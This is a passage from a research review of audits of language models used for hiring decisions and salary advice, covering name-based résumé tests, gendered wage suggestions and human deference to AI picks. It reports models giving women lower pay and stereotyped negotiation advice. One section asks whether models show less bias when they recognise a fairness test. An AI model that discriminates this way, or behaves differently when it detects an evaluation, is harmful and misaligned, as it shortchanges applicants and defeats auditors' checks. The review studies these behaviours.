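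Llama 3.1 chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of jobs in personal care. The pay gap in its choices disappeared when the researchers compared similar jobs in the same occupation and state, so the gap came from steering women into different kinds of work. About 2% of the advertisements stated a preference for a man or a woman, and Llama 3.1 followed it in almost nine out of ten cases.

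Wang and colleagues found, by contrast, that the advantage for women was larger in better-paid occupations. One possible reason is that their models compared two full résumés. Llama 3.1 had only a title to distinguish the candidates, so it may have relied on stereotypes more than it would with real applications.

### An audit that found no reliable bias

In a study of charitable aid, language models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the same pattern would appear in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

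In each field, the researchers took 12 profiles and put 40 different names on each. They asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four applicants. Before collecting data, they planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three response formats and four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each compared with White applicants, and women compared with men). None showed a statistically significant difference after a correction for the number of tests. In hiring, profiles with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than those with White names. The callback rate was 0.2 percentage points higher for White names, a gap that could easily be chance.

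A null result may mean that there is no bias or that the test is too weak to find it. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and repeated the analysis. When they added a disparity of 0.50, the analysis estimated 0.48, and when they added 0.25, it estimated 0.19. Its estimates for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were roughly right but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

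They also used equivalence tests, which show that an effect is smaller than a limit set in advance if the whole range of plausible values lies inside that limit. For hiring ratings, the limit was 0.090 points, the size of the advantage for Black applicants in the aid study, and the plausible range ended just inside it, at 0.084. For hiring rankings, the limit was 0.067 positions, and the first batch of data was too imprecise to show whether the effect was smaller than that. After the researchers collected 12,000 more rankings of individual applicants, the range ended at 0.052. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result. The finding does not extend to rankings in lending or triage.

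These limits do not rule out effects as large as those in other audits. The rating advantage for Black names in hiring was about 0.04 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer advances the top half, that difference would produce a callback gap of about 1.6 percentage points, well within the range that Gao and colleagues report.

The yes-or-no result is less decisive than it looks. The five models made about 600 hiring decisions for each racial group, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points is roughly one decision. Changing the name probably left the answer the same for nearly every profile. There were only 12 profiles, and few may have been close enough to the borderline for a name to change the decision.

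Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data are not sufficient to establish that the order effect is larger.

Models may also show less bias when they recognise a test. When four applications were identical except for names that suggested different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the instructions allowed ties, so the equal rankings are not evidence that the models were masking a racial preference. In a separate session, the researchers showed the models the earlier requests and asked what they were for. The models labelled 89% of the otherwise identical sets as fairness tests, whether the names or the hobbies varied, compared with 2% of the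 sets in which the applications also differed in quality and none of the applications shown singly.

The models answered differently when the question was multiple choice. With "a test of fairness" among the options, they chose it for 70% of the sets with varied quality, but also for 74% of similar sets with no racial contrast. The answers in the models' own words are therefore a better guide to whether they recognise an audit. Those answers suggest that models would not often recognise one like Gao and colleagues' audit, which shows one candidate at a time, though the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models.

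### Why the audits disagree

The age of the model is only a partial explanation. Gao and colleagues tested a single model from 2023, GPT-3.5, and found that it favoured White names and men, but other audits of GPT-3.5 reached different conclusions. An and colleagues found that it favoured women and penalised Black men. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found moderately higher ratings for women and for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than for men and White applicants. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two earlier résumé studies that used the same version of ChatGPT 3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias and the other none. It is fairly clear that models since 2024 rarely favour White names in tests like these, but much less clear that older models consistently did.

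Gaebler and colleagues used more realistic material than most audits do. They obtained the applications of 801 people for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews, and changed the names, pronouns and other signs of identity. Eight models rated each version from 1 to 5. The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Without a check like this, an audit may find no bias only because the model did not infer race or gender from the names. Instructing GPT-3.5 to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines did not remove the pattern. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the researchers suggest that post-training may be the cause.

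The direction of a model's racial bias can depend on how a text signals race. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about people described in short texts. Every model was more likely to call a person hireable when the text used a Black name instead of a White one, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. A second experiment compared texts with the same content in standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Every model was less likely to call the dialect speaker hireable, by an average of 30.5 percentage points.

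Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected, and perhaps overcorrected, the bias that is easiest to check. The same models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points, so a rubric that included that trait could penalise applicants whom the models favoured overall. The dialect result rests on only 15 pairs of short self-introductions. Few people write a résumé in dialect, so the dialect penalty could matter more for interview transcripts or chat messages. Speech also varies with class and region, so a penalty even a fraction of this size could reduce social mobility more than the small gaps in the name audits.

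Wang and colleagues tested how a model responds to explicit statements of identity. A model would often not receive this information in practice, because US employers usually collect answers about race and disability separately from the application that a recruiter reads. A name is a more realistic signal of identity, but it is also more ambiguous.

The format of the question matters mostly because, when a model must choose between two people, their order can influence the choice more than their identities. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose women over men 54.8% of the time, but it chose whichever candidate was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. Researchers can randomise the order so that this effect cancels out on average, but a recruiter who asks about two applicants only once can't average it out.

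The strength of an application can also change the result. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names. One version of Claude scored strong résumés higher when they included a name, whatever race the name suggested, while one version of Gemini scored a weak résumé lower when it included a name. An audit that compares only White and Black names would miss both effects.

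Prompts in real workplaces may also be less careful than those in experiments. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tried to provoke bias in three current models by using weaker candidates, a casual prompt and language about "culture fit". Racial and gender bias stayed very small, but one open model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status, and the casual prompt led to a modest preference for applicants who seemed more experienced.

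Researchers can also create an apparent bias by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring prompt, applicants with Black names appeared to lose 0.32 rating points. They then found that the Black names were on different, weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

### From bare models to commercial products

All of these researchers wrote their own prompts and sent them directly to a model. An employer is more likely to buy software whose vendor has chosen the model, written the prompt and decided which parts of the application the model sees. The vendor may remove names, score each requirement separately or combine the model's output with other data, and any of these choices could reduce or increase bias.

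Vohra and Ravikiran tested one small part of this difference by having the models submit their hiring decisions through a software function, as an automated system would. The callback gap was 1.5 points in favour of Black names, with a plausible range from 1.2 points in favour of White names to 4.2 in favour of Black names. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as most of those in the 14-model audit.

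Hiding applicants' names may not change the results much. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity from the teaching applications, the relative selection rates of different groups changed little. Models could still infer race and gender, much as Parasurama and Sedoc's classifiers could infer gender.

Selection rates also depend on who applies and where the employer sets the cut-off, and an audit with invented candidates cannot show these effects. Among the real teaching applicants, GPT-3.5 gave its top rating to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to White ones. When the second-highest rating also counted as a pass, White applicants did better, and with a still lower cut-off the groups were about equal. The sample was too small for precise estimates, but the same scores could favour different groups at two employers with different cut-offs.

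An audit can also go out of date when a vendor changes models. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the racial gap was 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023, 0.61 in favour of Black names in 2024, and nearly zero in 2026. An employer may not know which of these models its software uses. To find out how a product treats applicants, researchers would need the vendor's records of real applications and decisions, as Bommasani and colleagues had for pymetrics. Such records could also show whether products from different vendors reject the same people.

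## Bias in suggested wages

Recent models mostly give women slightly higher hiring scores than men, or score them equally. Their wage suggestions more often favour men, and some models show both patterns.

In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger and colleagues asked four versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 what opening salary to propose for a recent graduate negotiating a programme manager job at Google. Half of the prompts were written as the graduate and half as the hiring manager. ChatGPT suggested higher salaries to graduates than to managers, as a human adviser might. The median suggestions differed by $7,500 with the oldest version and by $25,000 with GPT-4 Turbo.

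Gender had a much smaller effect. All four versions suggested roughly $1,000 more, or about 1% of the salary, for graduates who gave he/him pronouns than for those who gave she/her. When the hiring manager asked, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o showed no reliable difference between "he" and "she". Mentioning pronouns at all could matter more than which ones they were. One version of GPT-3.5 suggested $3,936 more for graduates who gave they/them pronouns than for those who gave none.

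### Advice to workers

Born, Curhan and Bowles ran 86,000 queries in two experiments for *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. The first used 6,000 open-ended prompts that were based on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach and that stated the person's gender. Men got higher pay suggestions in all six combinations of occupation and age. The second experiment sent 20,000 queries to each of four models and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models suggested higher salaries for men than for women with the same qualifications, experience and job. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the largest, at $15,915.

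The average gap across the four models was $5,820, but the researchers distrust this figure because it depends on how much weight each model gets. With equal weights, Claude accounts for about two thirds of it, and the average gap for the other three models is about $2,500. Weighting the models by how many people ask each one about pay would give a different average.

All four models also suggested a wider negotiating range for men. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, and GPT-5.4-mini's spanned $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as encouraging men to consider more outcomes. But a wider range is not necessarily better advice, because it may include a lower minimum. A model that set its range at a fixed percentage of the salary would also give men wider ranges if it suggested higher salaries for them.

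The advice to women and men also differed on terms other than salary. In the open-ended experiment, 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave were in advice to women. Advice to men contained 61% of the mentions of stock options and other equity, and 89% of those of client engagement. In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. The odds of ranking remote or hybrid work higher were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the odds of ranking equity higher were 0.61 times as high. The prompts included no information about children or preferences.

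Born and colleagues also asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to prioritise it for women (correlation 0.71). Some of the differences arise from ranking itself, because moving parental leave up a list moves something else down. But the open-ended answers, which didn't have this constraint, showed a similar pattern.

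Advice about which terms to request could matter as much as the suggested salary. A candidate can make only so many requests, and a woman who uses hers to ask for flexible hours may never bring up equity. She might prefer the flexible hours, but the model has no evidence of that beyond her name. She also can't see what advice a man would have received, whereas an employer can at least compare the terms it gives to men and women.

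### The $280,000 and $400,000 answers

News coverage took the best-known figures on biased salary advice, $280,000 for a woman and $400,000 for a man, from *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*. The paper opens with them as an example of Claude 3.5 Haiku's advice for a senior job in medicine, one of 40 combinations of model, field and seniority in the main experiment. They are not the study's average. The model's answers varied from run to run even for that combination, so a single pair would be weak evidence of the typical gap.

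For the full experiment, Sorokovikova and colleagues asked four models about junior and senior jobs in business administration, engineering, law, medicine and social sciences. The user stated a sex, an ethnicity or a migration status, as in "I am a migrant." For each of the 40 combinations of model, field and seniority, the researchers made ten comparisons, one between the sexes, six between ethnic groups and three between kinds of migrant. Of the 400 comparisons, 111 (27.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold, so the bias is real, although most comparisons did not show it.

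Where suggested wages differed, they were often lower for women than for men, and sometimes lower for Black and Hispanic users. Among migrants, expatriates tended to get the highest figures and refugees the lowest. These labels may carry some information about work, since "expatriate" often suggests a professional on a foreign assignment and "refugee" may suggest someone whose qualifications are hard to transfer.

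The researchers then combined the descriptions that had produced the highest and lowest averages. A "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher wage suggestions than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests, so the differences can add up. But the researchers chose the two extremes, which makes this weak evidence about ordinary users. Few people would describe themselves this way in one question, but a chatbot with a memory may have learned the same facts from earlier conversations.

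### Estimates for employers

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, studied the employer's side. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training.

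The male version of the résumé had the higher average pay estimate in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average, or $756 to $2,715. Telling the model it was a fairness-trained expert did not reliably shrink the gap. Telling it to use only the name, while still showing it the whole résumé, widened the gap in eight of the ten cases.

These versions differed in more than names and pronouns. In one résumé, the female version described "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version described "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more, so Keita and colleagues ran a second experiment on 300 résumés with four of the models. This time they also paired the male name and pronouns with the female-coded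 wording, and the female name and pronouns with the male-coded wording. Testing all four combinations let them split the total gap into the effect of the name and pronouns and the effect of the wording.

| Model, as ordinary recruiter | Effect of male name and pronouns | Effect of male-coded wording | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (could be chance) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
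| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

Only the first column of results is a strict paired audit of gender, and it shows a gap of about 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models. When the models acted as the senior expert, only Llama still had a clear gap from the name and pronouns, at 1.99%. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in every model. So if men and women describe themselves in different terms, an employer who hides names would remove only part of the difference. However, the researchers chose the wording to match stereotypes, and men's and women's real résumés may differ less.

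*When AI Sets Wages*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai, provides the main evidence against a general bias towards men. The researchers collected 60,000 freelancer profiles from an online marketplace and asked eight models to set an hourly rate for each. To test for gender bias, they removed existing names and added a sentence such as "Hi! My name is Emma" or "Hi! My name is Liam", using common names from the freelancer's country. None of the models showed a significant gender gap in any occupation or at any level of experience.

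In the detailed results, which are for GPT-4o, asking the model to pay attention to gender and adjust the rate did not create a gender gap. A gap appeared only when the prompt claimed that men (or women) charged much more and told the model to do the same. The premium was then 19.8% for men or 22.2% for women.

This large null result is hard to dismiss, but it concerns a different task from the other audits. The freelancers were selling services by the hour, and the model was given a detailed description of what they offered. Born and colleagues deliberately gave little information about their candidates, which leaves more room for assumptions based on gender. Both audits tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. It suggested higher salaries for men in the negotiation study but showed no gender gap in freelance rates, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results.

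### Country, age, race and university

Country had a far larger effect than gender in the freelance study. GPT-4o recommended an average of $71.12 an hour for profiles from the US. When Cohen and colleagues changed only the location to the Philippines, the average fell by more than half, to $32.81. Changing the location of Philippine profiles to the US roughly doubled the average, from $19.07 to $39.40.

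The standard prompt included an instruction to base the rate partly on location, so some of this difference comes from the model following that instruction. But a forceful instruction to ignore location still left a gap of 24.7% for the Philippine profiles.

GPT-4o also favoured older workers, recommending 46% more for a 60-year-old than for a 22-year-old ($36.80 an hour compared with $25.21). The paper also gives a second pair of averages, $35.36 and $26.29, which would make the premium about 34%. The researchers had removed every sign of experience from the profiles, so the model may have used age as a substitute for it. That would be reasonable on average, but it would underpay a skilled 22-year-old. A strong instruction to ignore age reduced the premium only to 42.6%. Higher suggested pay might also make older applicants less attractive to hire, and Kline and colleagues found that applicants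 over 40 already got slightly fewer contacts from large US companies.

The evidence on race is less consistent. With Keita and colleagues' ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were significant for Llama. Across models, Asian versions tended to get the highest estimates, and White and Native American versions the lowest. In a separate check, however, models correctly identified the White versions only 8% of the time. In most of the other cases, they answered that the race could not be determined. The low estimates for White versions may therefore reflect the lack of a clear racial signal rather than a penalty for being White.

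An earlier audit, which used more than 750,000 prompts, also complicates the findings on gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that the hiring and salary recommendations in that audit favoured White women's names. Keita and colleagues put the audit's largest salary differences between groups at about 5%.

University names had a more consistent effect in Geiger and colleagues' audit. Naming a degree from Harvard, MIT, Stanford or Princeton raised the suggested salary by between $4,241 and $8,090 compared with naming no university, depending on the university and the version of ChatGPT. These increases are at least four times the gender gap in the same study. Three of the four versions suggested the lowest salaries for graduates of the University of Phoenix's online programme.

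Some of the premium for famous universities may reflect real differences in pay, but the premiums did not seem to be a reliable measure of quality. On average, the models added $1,397 for a degree from Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels, and $801 for one from Cambridge State University, which Louisiana had closed as a diploma mill.

The university premium may affect social mobility more than the gender gap does, because students at elite universities come disproportionately from rich families. A tool that adds thousands of dollars to a suggested wage for a Harvard degree, beyond what the graduate's skills justify, would make children's incomes depend more on their parents' incomes.

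### More hireable but lower paid

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested the same models on hiring and pay, using 120 real résumés from 24 fields. They changed either the first name or the pronouns after a gender-neutral name. For each résumé, the models gave a qualification rating from 1 to 10, a hiring decision and a total annual compensation.

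On average across models, women were 14.46% more likely than otherwise identical men to be hired, and they usually got higher ratings for their qualifications. But five of the seven models, all except GPT-4 and Gemini, suggested lower pay for women. The largest gap was in consulting, where Mistral suggested 89 cents for a woman for every dollar for a man in one version of the test. Across all fields, the gap was under 3 cents.

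With ordinary first names and the basic hiring question, only two of six models showed a statistically significant gender difference in hiring decisions. The paper appeared in 2026, but its models date from 2023 and early 2024, so it cannot show how current models behave.

Evidence from newer models supports the contrast between callbacks and suggested salaries. Three of the four models in Born and colleagues' second experiment were also in Gao and colleagues' callback audit. All three suggested lower salaries to women in the experiment, but in the audit GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no significant gender gap and Llama 3.3 70B slightly favoured women. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* reports a similar contrast within one study. When its models marked users' answers to test questions, every significant difference favoured women, even when the answers were wrong.

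One possible explanation is that developers have trained models to avoid discrimination where people expect it. Rejecting a woman's résumé is the standard example of a biased algorithm, while a slightly low salary suggestion looks harmless on its own. Wang and colleagues showed that post-training increased the advantage for women in hiring choices. Testing the same models' salary suggestions before and after post-training would show whether post-training created the pay gap, reduced it or left it unchanged.

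The models may also be reproducing the lower salaries for women in their training text. If so, the suggested pay gap should be larger in occupations where the real gap is larger, and it should shrink when the prompt gives the employer's actual pay range, because the model has less to infer. Born and colleagues' audit cannot separate this explanation from one based on post-training.

The format of the answer could also matter, because a yes-or-no decision shows a difference only if it crosses a threshold, whereas a salary estimate can change by $1,000. This would explain why a small bias appears only in pay, but not why hiring and pay favour different groups. Researchers could test this by asking the same model whether a candidate deserves at least $100,000, at least $105,000 and so on, and comparing the results with its direct estimate.

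The model's answers may also reflect an assumption that women will accept lower pay, which would make them cheaper to employ and therefore more attractive to hire. Gerszberg and colleagues asked about hiring and pay in separate queries, so the hiring decision did not directly affect the salary, but the same assumption could influence both answers. Asking separately for the market rate and the lowest offer the candidate would accept would help to reveal it. If the gender gap appeared only in the second answer, it would reflect an assumption about bargaining rather than the value of the work.

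### Accurate prediction and fair advice

If employers pay women less for the same work, a lower suggested wage for a woman might be correct. Whether it is also biased depends partly on what the user wanted to know.

The best argument for the lower figure is that workers need accurate information. A woman deciding whether to leave her job wants to know what she is likely to be offered, and an answer that ignores discrimination could mislead her. As Geiger and colleagues note, women and minorities often negotiate less aggressively because people treat them worse when they push hard. If asking for a high wage would lose a woman the offer, a lower suggestion could protect her. Similarly, a freelancer in the Philippines might find no clients at the American rate. And if more women than men want flexible work, mentioning it to women first could be useful personalisation.

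The opposing argument is that a model cannot infer from an average what a particular person wants or can get. Born and colleagues describe applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her preferences as statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. They add that these preferences depend on circumstances. In one study they cite, men and women differed less in their stated preference for family-friendly terms when researchers made the long-term cost in pay clear.

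There is also little reason to assume that the models are accurate. Born and colleagues' four models gave gaps from $1,594 to $15,915 for the same kinds of candidate, and these cannot all be right. Gerszberg and colleagues cite a figure that women working full time in the US earned about 84 cents for every dollar men earned in 2024, but this compares people in different jobs. Some of that 16% gap comes from differences in job and experience, so a model that applied all of it to a prompt that already states both would count those differences twice.

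Models make other errors about pay and work. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that putting an AI job title on an otherwise identical job raised 11 models' salary predictions by 10.2%, about 7% more than the real difference in pay justified. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues asked four models to invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 US occupations. The models tended to give nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender, which exaggerates real gender divisions. Neither study measured the accuracy of pay suggestions for women, but their results make it risky to treat a model's output as a neutral summary of the labour market.

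A direct test would compare suggested wages with actual offers to equally qualified men and women applying for the same jobs. An accurate model would have an average error close to zero for each group. None of these audits makes that comparison, partly because employers rarely publish individual offers.

Even a perfectly accurate salary prediction would not settle what a worker should ask for. Suppose an employer is willing to pay anyone $100,000 for a job. Men usually ask for $100,000 and women for $96,000, and each gets what they ask for. A model that predicts $96,000 for a woman is right, but if she asks for that amount, she loses $4,000 that the employer would have paid. If the employer would instead withdraw the offer from any woman who asked for more than $96,000, the same prediction may be good advice for a woman who needs the job. A model cannot distinguish these situations from past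 salaries alone. It could give her the full salary range for the job, explain the risk, and leave the choice to her.

The case for suggesting a lower wage for a woman is much weaker when the employer asks. To value a job, an employer needs information about the work and the candidate's skills, and gender adds no information about either. A model that correctly predicts that a woman will accept $96,000 would help the employer in the first example pay her $4,000 less than a man for the same work.

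## How far employers and job seekers follow the model

A recruiter can overrule a hiring score, and a job seeker can ask for higher pay than a chatbot suggests. A biased output therefore does harm only if it affects the decision or wage. Many employers count on human review to catch a model's mistakes. In a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

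### A laboratory test of human review

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased model when they screen résumés. They recruited 528 US adults online and showed each of them a job description and the résumés of five men. Two were White, two belonged to one other racial group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three people for the next stage. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, and anyone who avoided the unqualified one had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

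Each participant first chose without any AI. They then saw three more sets of candidates with simulated AI recommendations, which were even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the preference for White candidates in embedding models from Wilson and Caliskan's earlier audit, or its mirror image. Under severe bias, the AI recommended everyone from one group and no one from the other. These are the results for well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner:

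| AI recommendations | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Even-handed | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

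Reversing the moderate bias changed the recommendations by 47 percentage points and the participants' choices by 50, so the pass-through was roughly 100%. Reversing the severe bias changed their choices by 81 points out of a possible 100, and by 71 points for low-paid jobs such as housekeeper.

Participants who doubted the AI's recommendations often followed them anyway. For well-paid jobs, those who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when the AI was severely biased against White candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. This may be because people notice familiar kinds of bias more easily.

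Some participants took an implicit association test before screening, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose against a stereotype, for instance by picking Black candidates for well-paid jobs. This is weak support for using such a test as a safeguard. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, and the test scores did not predict participants' choices.

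The experiment probably overstates how closely recruiters follow a model. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting the recommendation and saved themselves effort. Nobody's job depended on the result. Participants may have deferred to the AI without noticing race. But near-ties are also common in real hiring, especially close to a cut-off, and a busy recruiter may have less than four minutes.

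### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Professional recruiters at Jobindex, the largest job portal in Denmark, followed recommendations less closely. They search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about each vacancy, and the search results hide names, photos and gender. Since 2023, they have also received an optional list of 100 candidates from a program that compares the text of the job advertisement with each CV.

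Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. Automatically contacting the program's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.699. The ratio was 0.813 for recruiters who skipped the program's list and 0.854 for those who used it.

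The recruiters who used the list chose selectively from it. The top recommendations for their vacancies had a ratio of 0.710, while the people they contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791, so human review removed a little over a quarter of the shortfall from parity. The recruiters then searched the database themselves, and the candidates they added had a ratio of 0.876.

The recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the vacancies where they used it may differ from those where they didn't. This makes Kaya and Bogers' conclusion that recruiters and AI together are fairer than recruiters alone uncertain. The size of the advantage is also unclear, because their paper reports a significant difference of 0.063 but gives averages that differ by only 0.041.

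These ratios also don't compare equally qualified people, because they include everyone in the database, and women and men tend to have different occupations and experience. The ratio was 0.37 among candidates in telecommunications and 3.19 among those in hairdressing and personal care. Measuring how much of the overall gap is bias would require a paired audit of the program.

The recruiters had more freedom than the laboratory participants. They looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy, usually contacted around 20 people, and could search beyond the list. Women's share rose at each stage, from a ratio of 0.734 among the candidates the recruiters saw to 0.783 among those whose details they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. An employer who sees only the ten highest scores from 500 applications cannot correct the model in this way, because nobody reads the other 490.

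### AI interviews and who gets through

Following a model can also improve hiring. A résumé contains little information about someone with a short career, and an AI interviewer can question thousands of applicants recruiters would not have time to meet.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Better Together*) tested an AI interviewer made by micro1, where two of the researchers work. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed a 30–40 minute interview. Some recruiters saw only the résumés and a résumé score, while others also saw the AI's report on each applicant's skills. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which group of recruiters had chosen them. About 46% of the finalists chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of the others, a difference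 of 17.5 percentage points (standard error 8.5).

The recruiters acted on the reports. Their finalists had lower résumé scores than the other finalists but were 25 percentage points more likely to have at least mid-level ratings on every skill. A second experiment added the AI interview to the normal hiring process for a junior software job with 34,493 applicants. The pass rate was 20 percentage points higher with the interview, but this estimate comes from only 70 finalists, and chance could explain the difference.

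The applicants who gained most from the AI's scores had weaker credentials. Aka and colleagues ranked applicants by résumé score and then by AI score. The third of applicants who rose most between the two rankings averaged 2.7 years of experience, compared with 5.6 years for the third who fell most, and they were less likely to have a master's degree. If people from poorer families have fewer credentials than their skills warrant, such a tool could increase social mobility. The study did not record family background, so this is a guess.

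Three quarters of the applicants the company invited to the AI interview never completed it, and in practice recruiters ignored them. Men were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points less likely to drop out than women. For each hour that a recruiter saved, applicants spent about 53 hours in total, which may be hardest on people who already work long shifts.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on customer service jobs in the Philippines. About 70,000 applicants were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent based on a language model, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and they offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to get a job and keep it for at least a month. The 2026 version of the study found no fall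 in the productivity of the people hired.

Recruiters still used their own judgement when the AI conducted interviews. They gave higher interview scores after AI interviews than after their own, but put less weight on those scores and more on a language test. In a survey of applicants, 3.30% reported gender discrimination after an AI interview and 5.98% after a human one. The lower rate is encouraging, but the survey measured what applicants perceived, and a gap in job offers could exist without their knowing. When Jabarian and Henkel gave applicants a choice, 78% chose the AI, and those who chose it tended to have lower test scores.

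*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on differences between groups. The researchers advertised three kinds of technology job in the US, received 3,296 applications and asked some applicants to record interview answers alone. Requiring the recorded interview lowered the share who continued by 45 percentage points, while requiring a live online interview lowered it by 17 points. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview.

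Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same recordings separately. The AI gave women and underrepresented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, and gave men, White applicants and Asian applicants lower ones. On shortlists based on the AI's scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of underrepresented minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' success in the job market a year later.

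For women, the higher scores probably outweighed the higher dropout rate. The results imply that about 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview. If equal numbers of men and women had applied, a 5.1-point difference in completion rates would leave women as roughly 47% of those who finished. That is a loss of 3 points, compared with a gain of 10 on the shortlist. Recruiters who overrode the AI's scores would reduce that gain. Following the scores closely does harm when the model is more biased than the recruiter and helps when it is less biased.

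### Salary requests on Hired.com

No experiment has yet measured how a language model's wage suggestion affects a worker's pay. The closest evidence comes from Hired.com, a recruitment platform for engineering jobs, where candidates had to state the salary they wanted. Employers saw the request and the résumé, and made an initial offer before any interview.

In *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, Roussille (2024) used data on more than 110,000 candidates and found that women requested salaries 2.9% lower than men with similar résumés. Employers' initial offers to women were 2.2% lower, and their final offers were 1.4% lower. These gaps in offers disappeared between men and women who had similar résumés and requested the same salary.

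Employers could still have been responding to something else that the lower requests reflected. A change to the website in 2018 provided a better test. Hired had left the box for the requested salary empty, but for some candidates it began to fill in the median initial offer to similar people. Candidates could change the number. The gender gaps in requests and initial offers fell to about zero, and women did not receive fewer offers as a result.

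An earlier attempt to close the gap in salary requests on Hired failed. The platform showed candidates a range of average salaries for their field, as Quartz's *A website had a novel idea to fix the gender pay gap* describes. Newser's *Will More Data Narrow the Wage Gap?* (2017) reports that women then placed themselves in the lower half of the range, and men with comparable skills in the upper half. A chatbot that gives both sexes the same wide range might therefore leave the gap unchanged, while a single figure could do more to close it.

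Hired based its figure on real offers, not a language model's output, and put it directly into the form, whereas a chatbot user has to decide whether to believe the answer and then use it. The study shows that one suggested number can change what a worker asks for, and that employers respond to the request. A lower number for women would probably work the same way and widen the gap.

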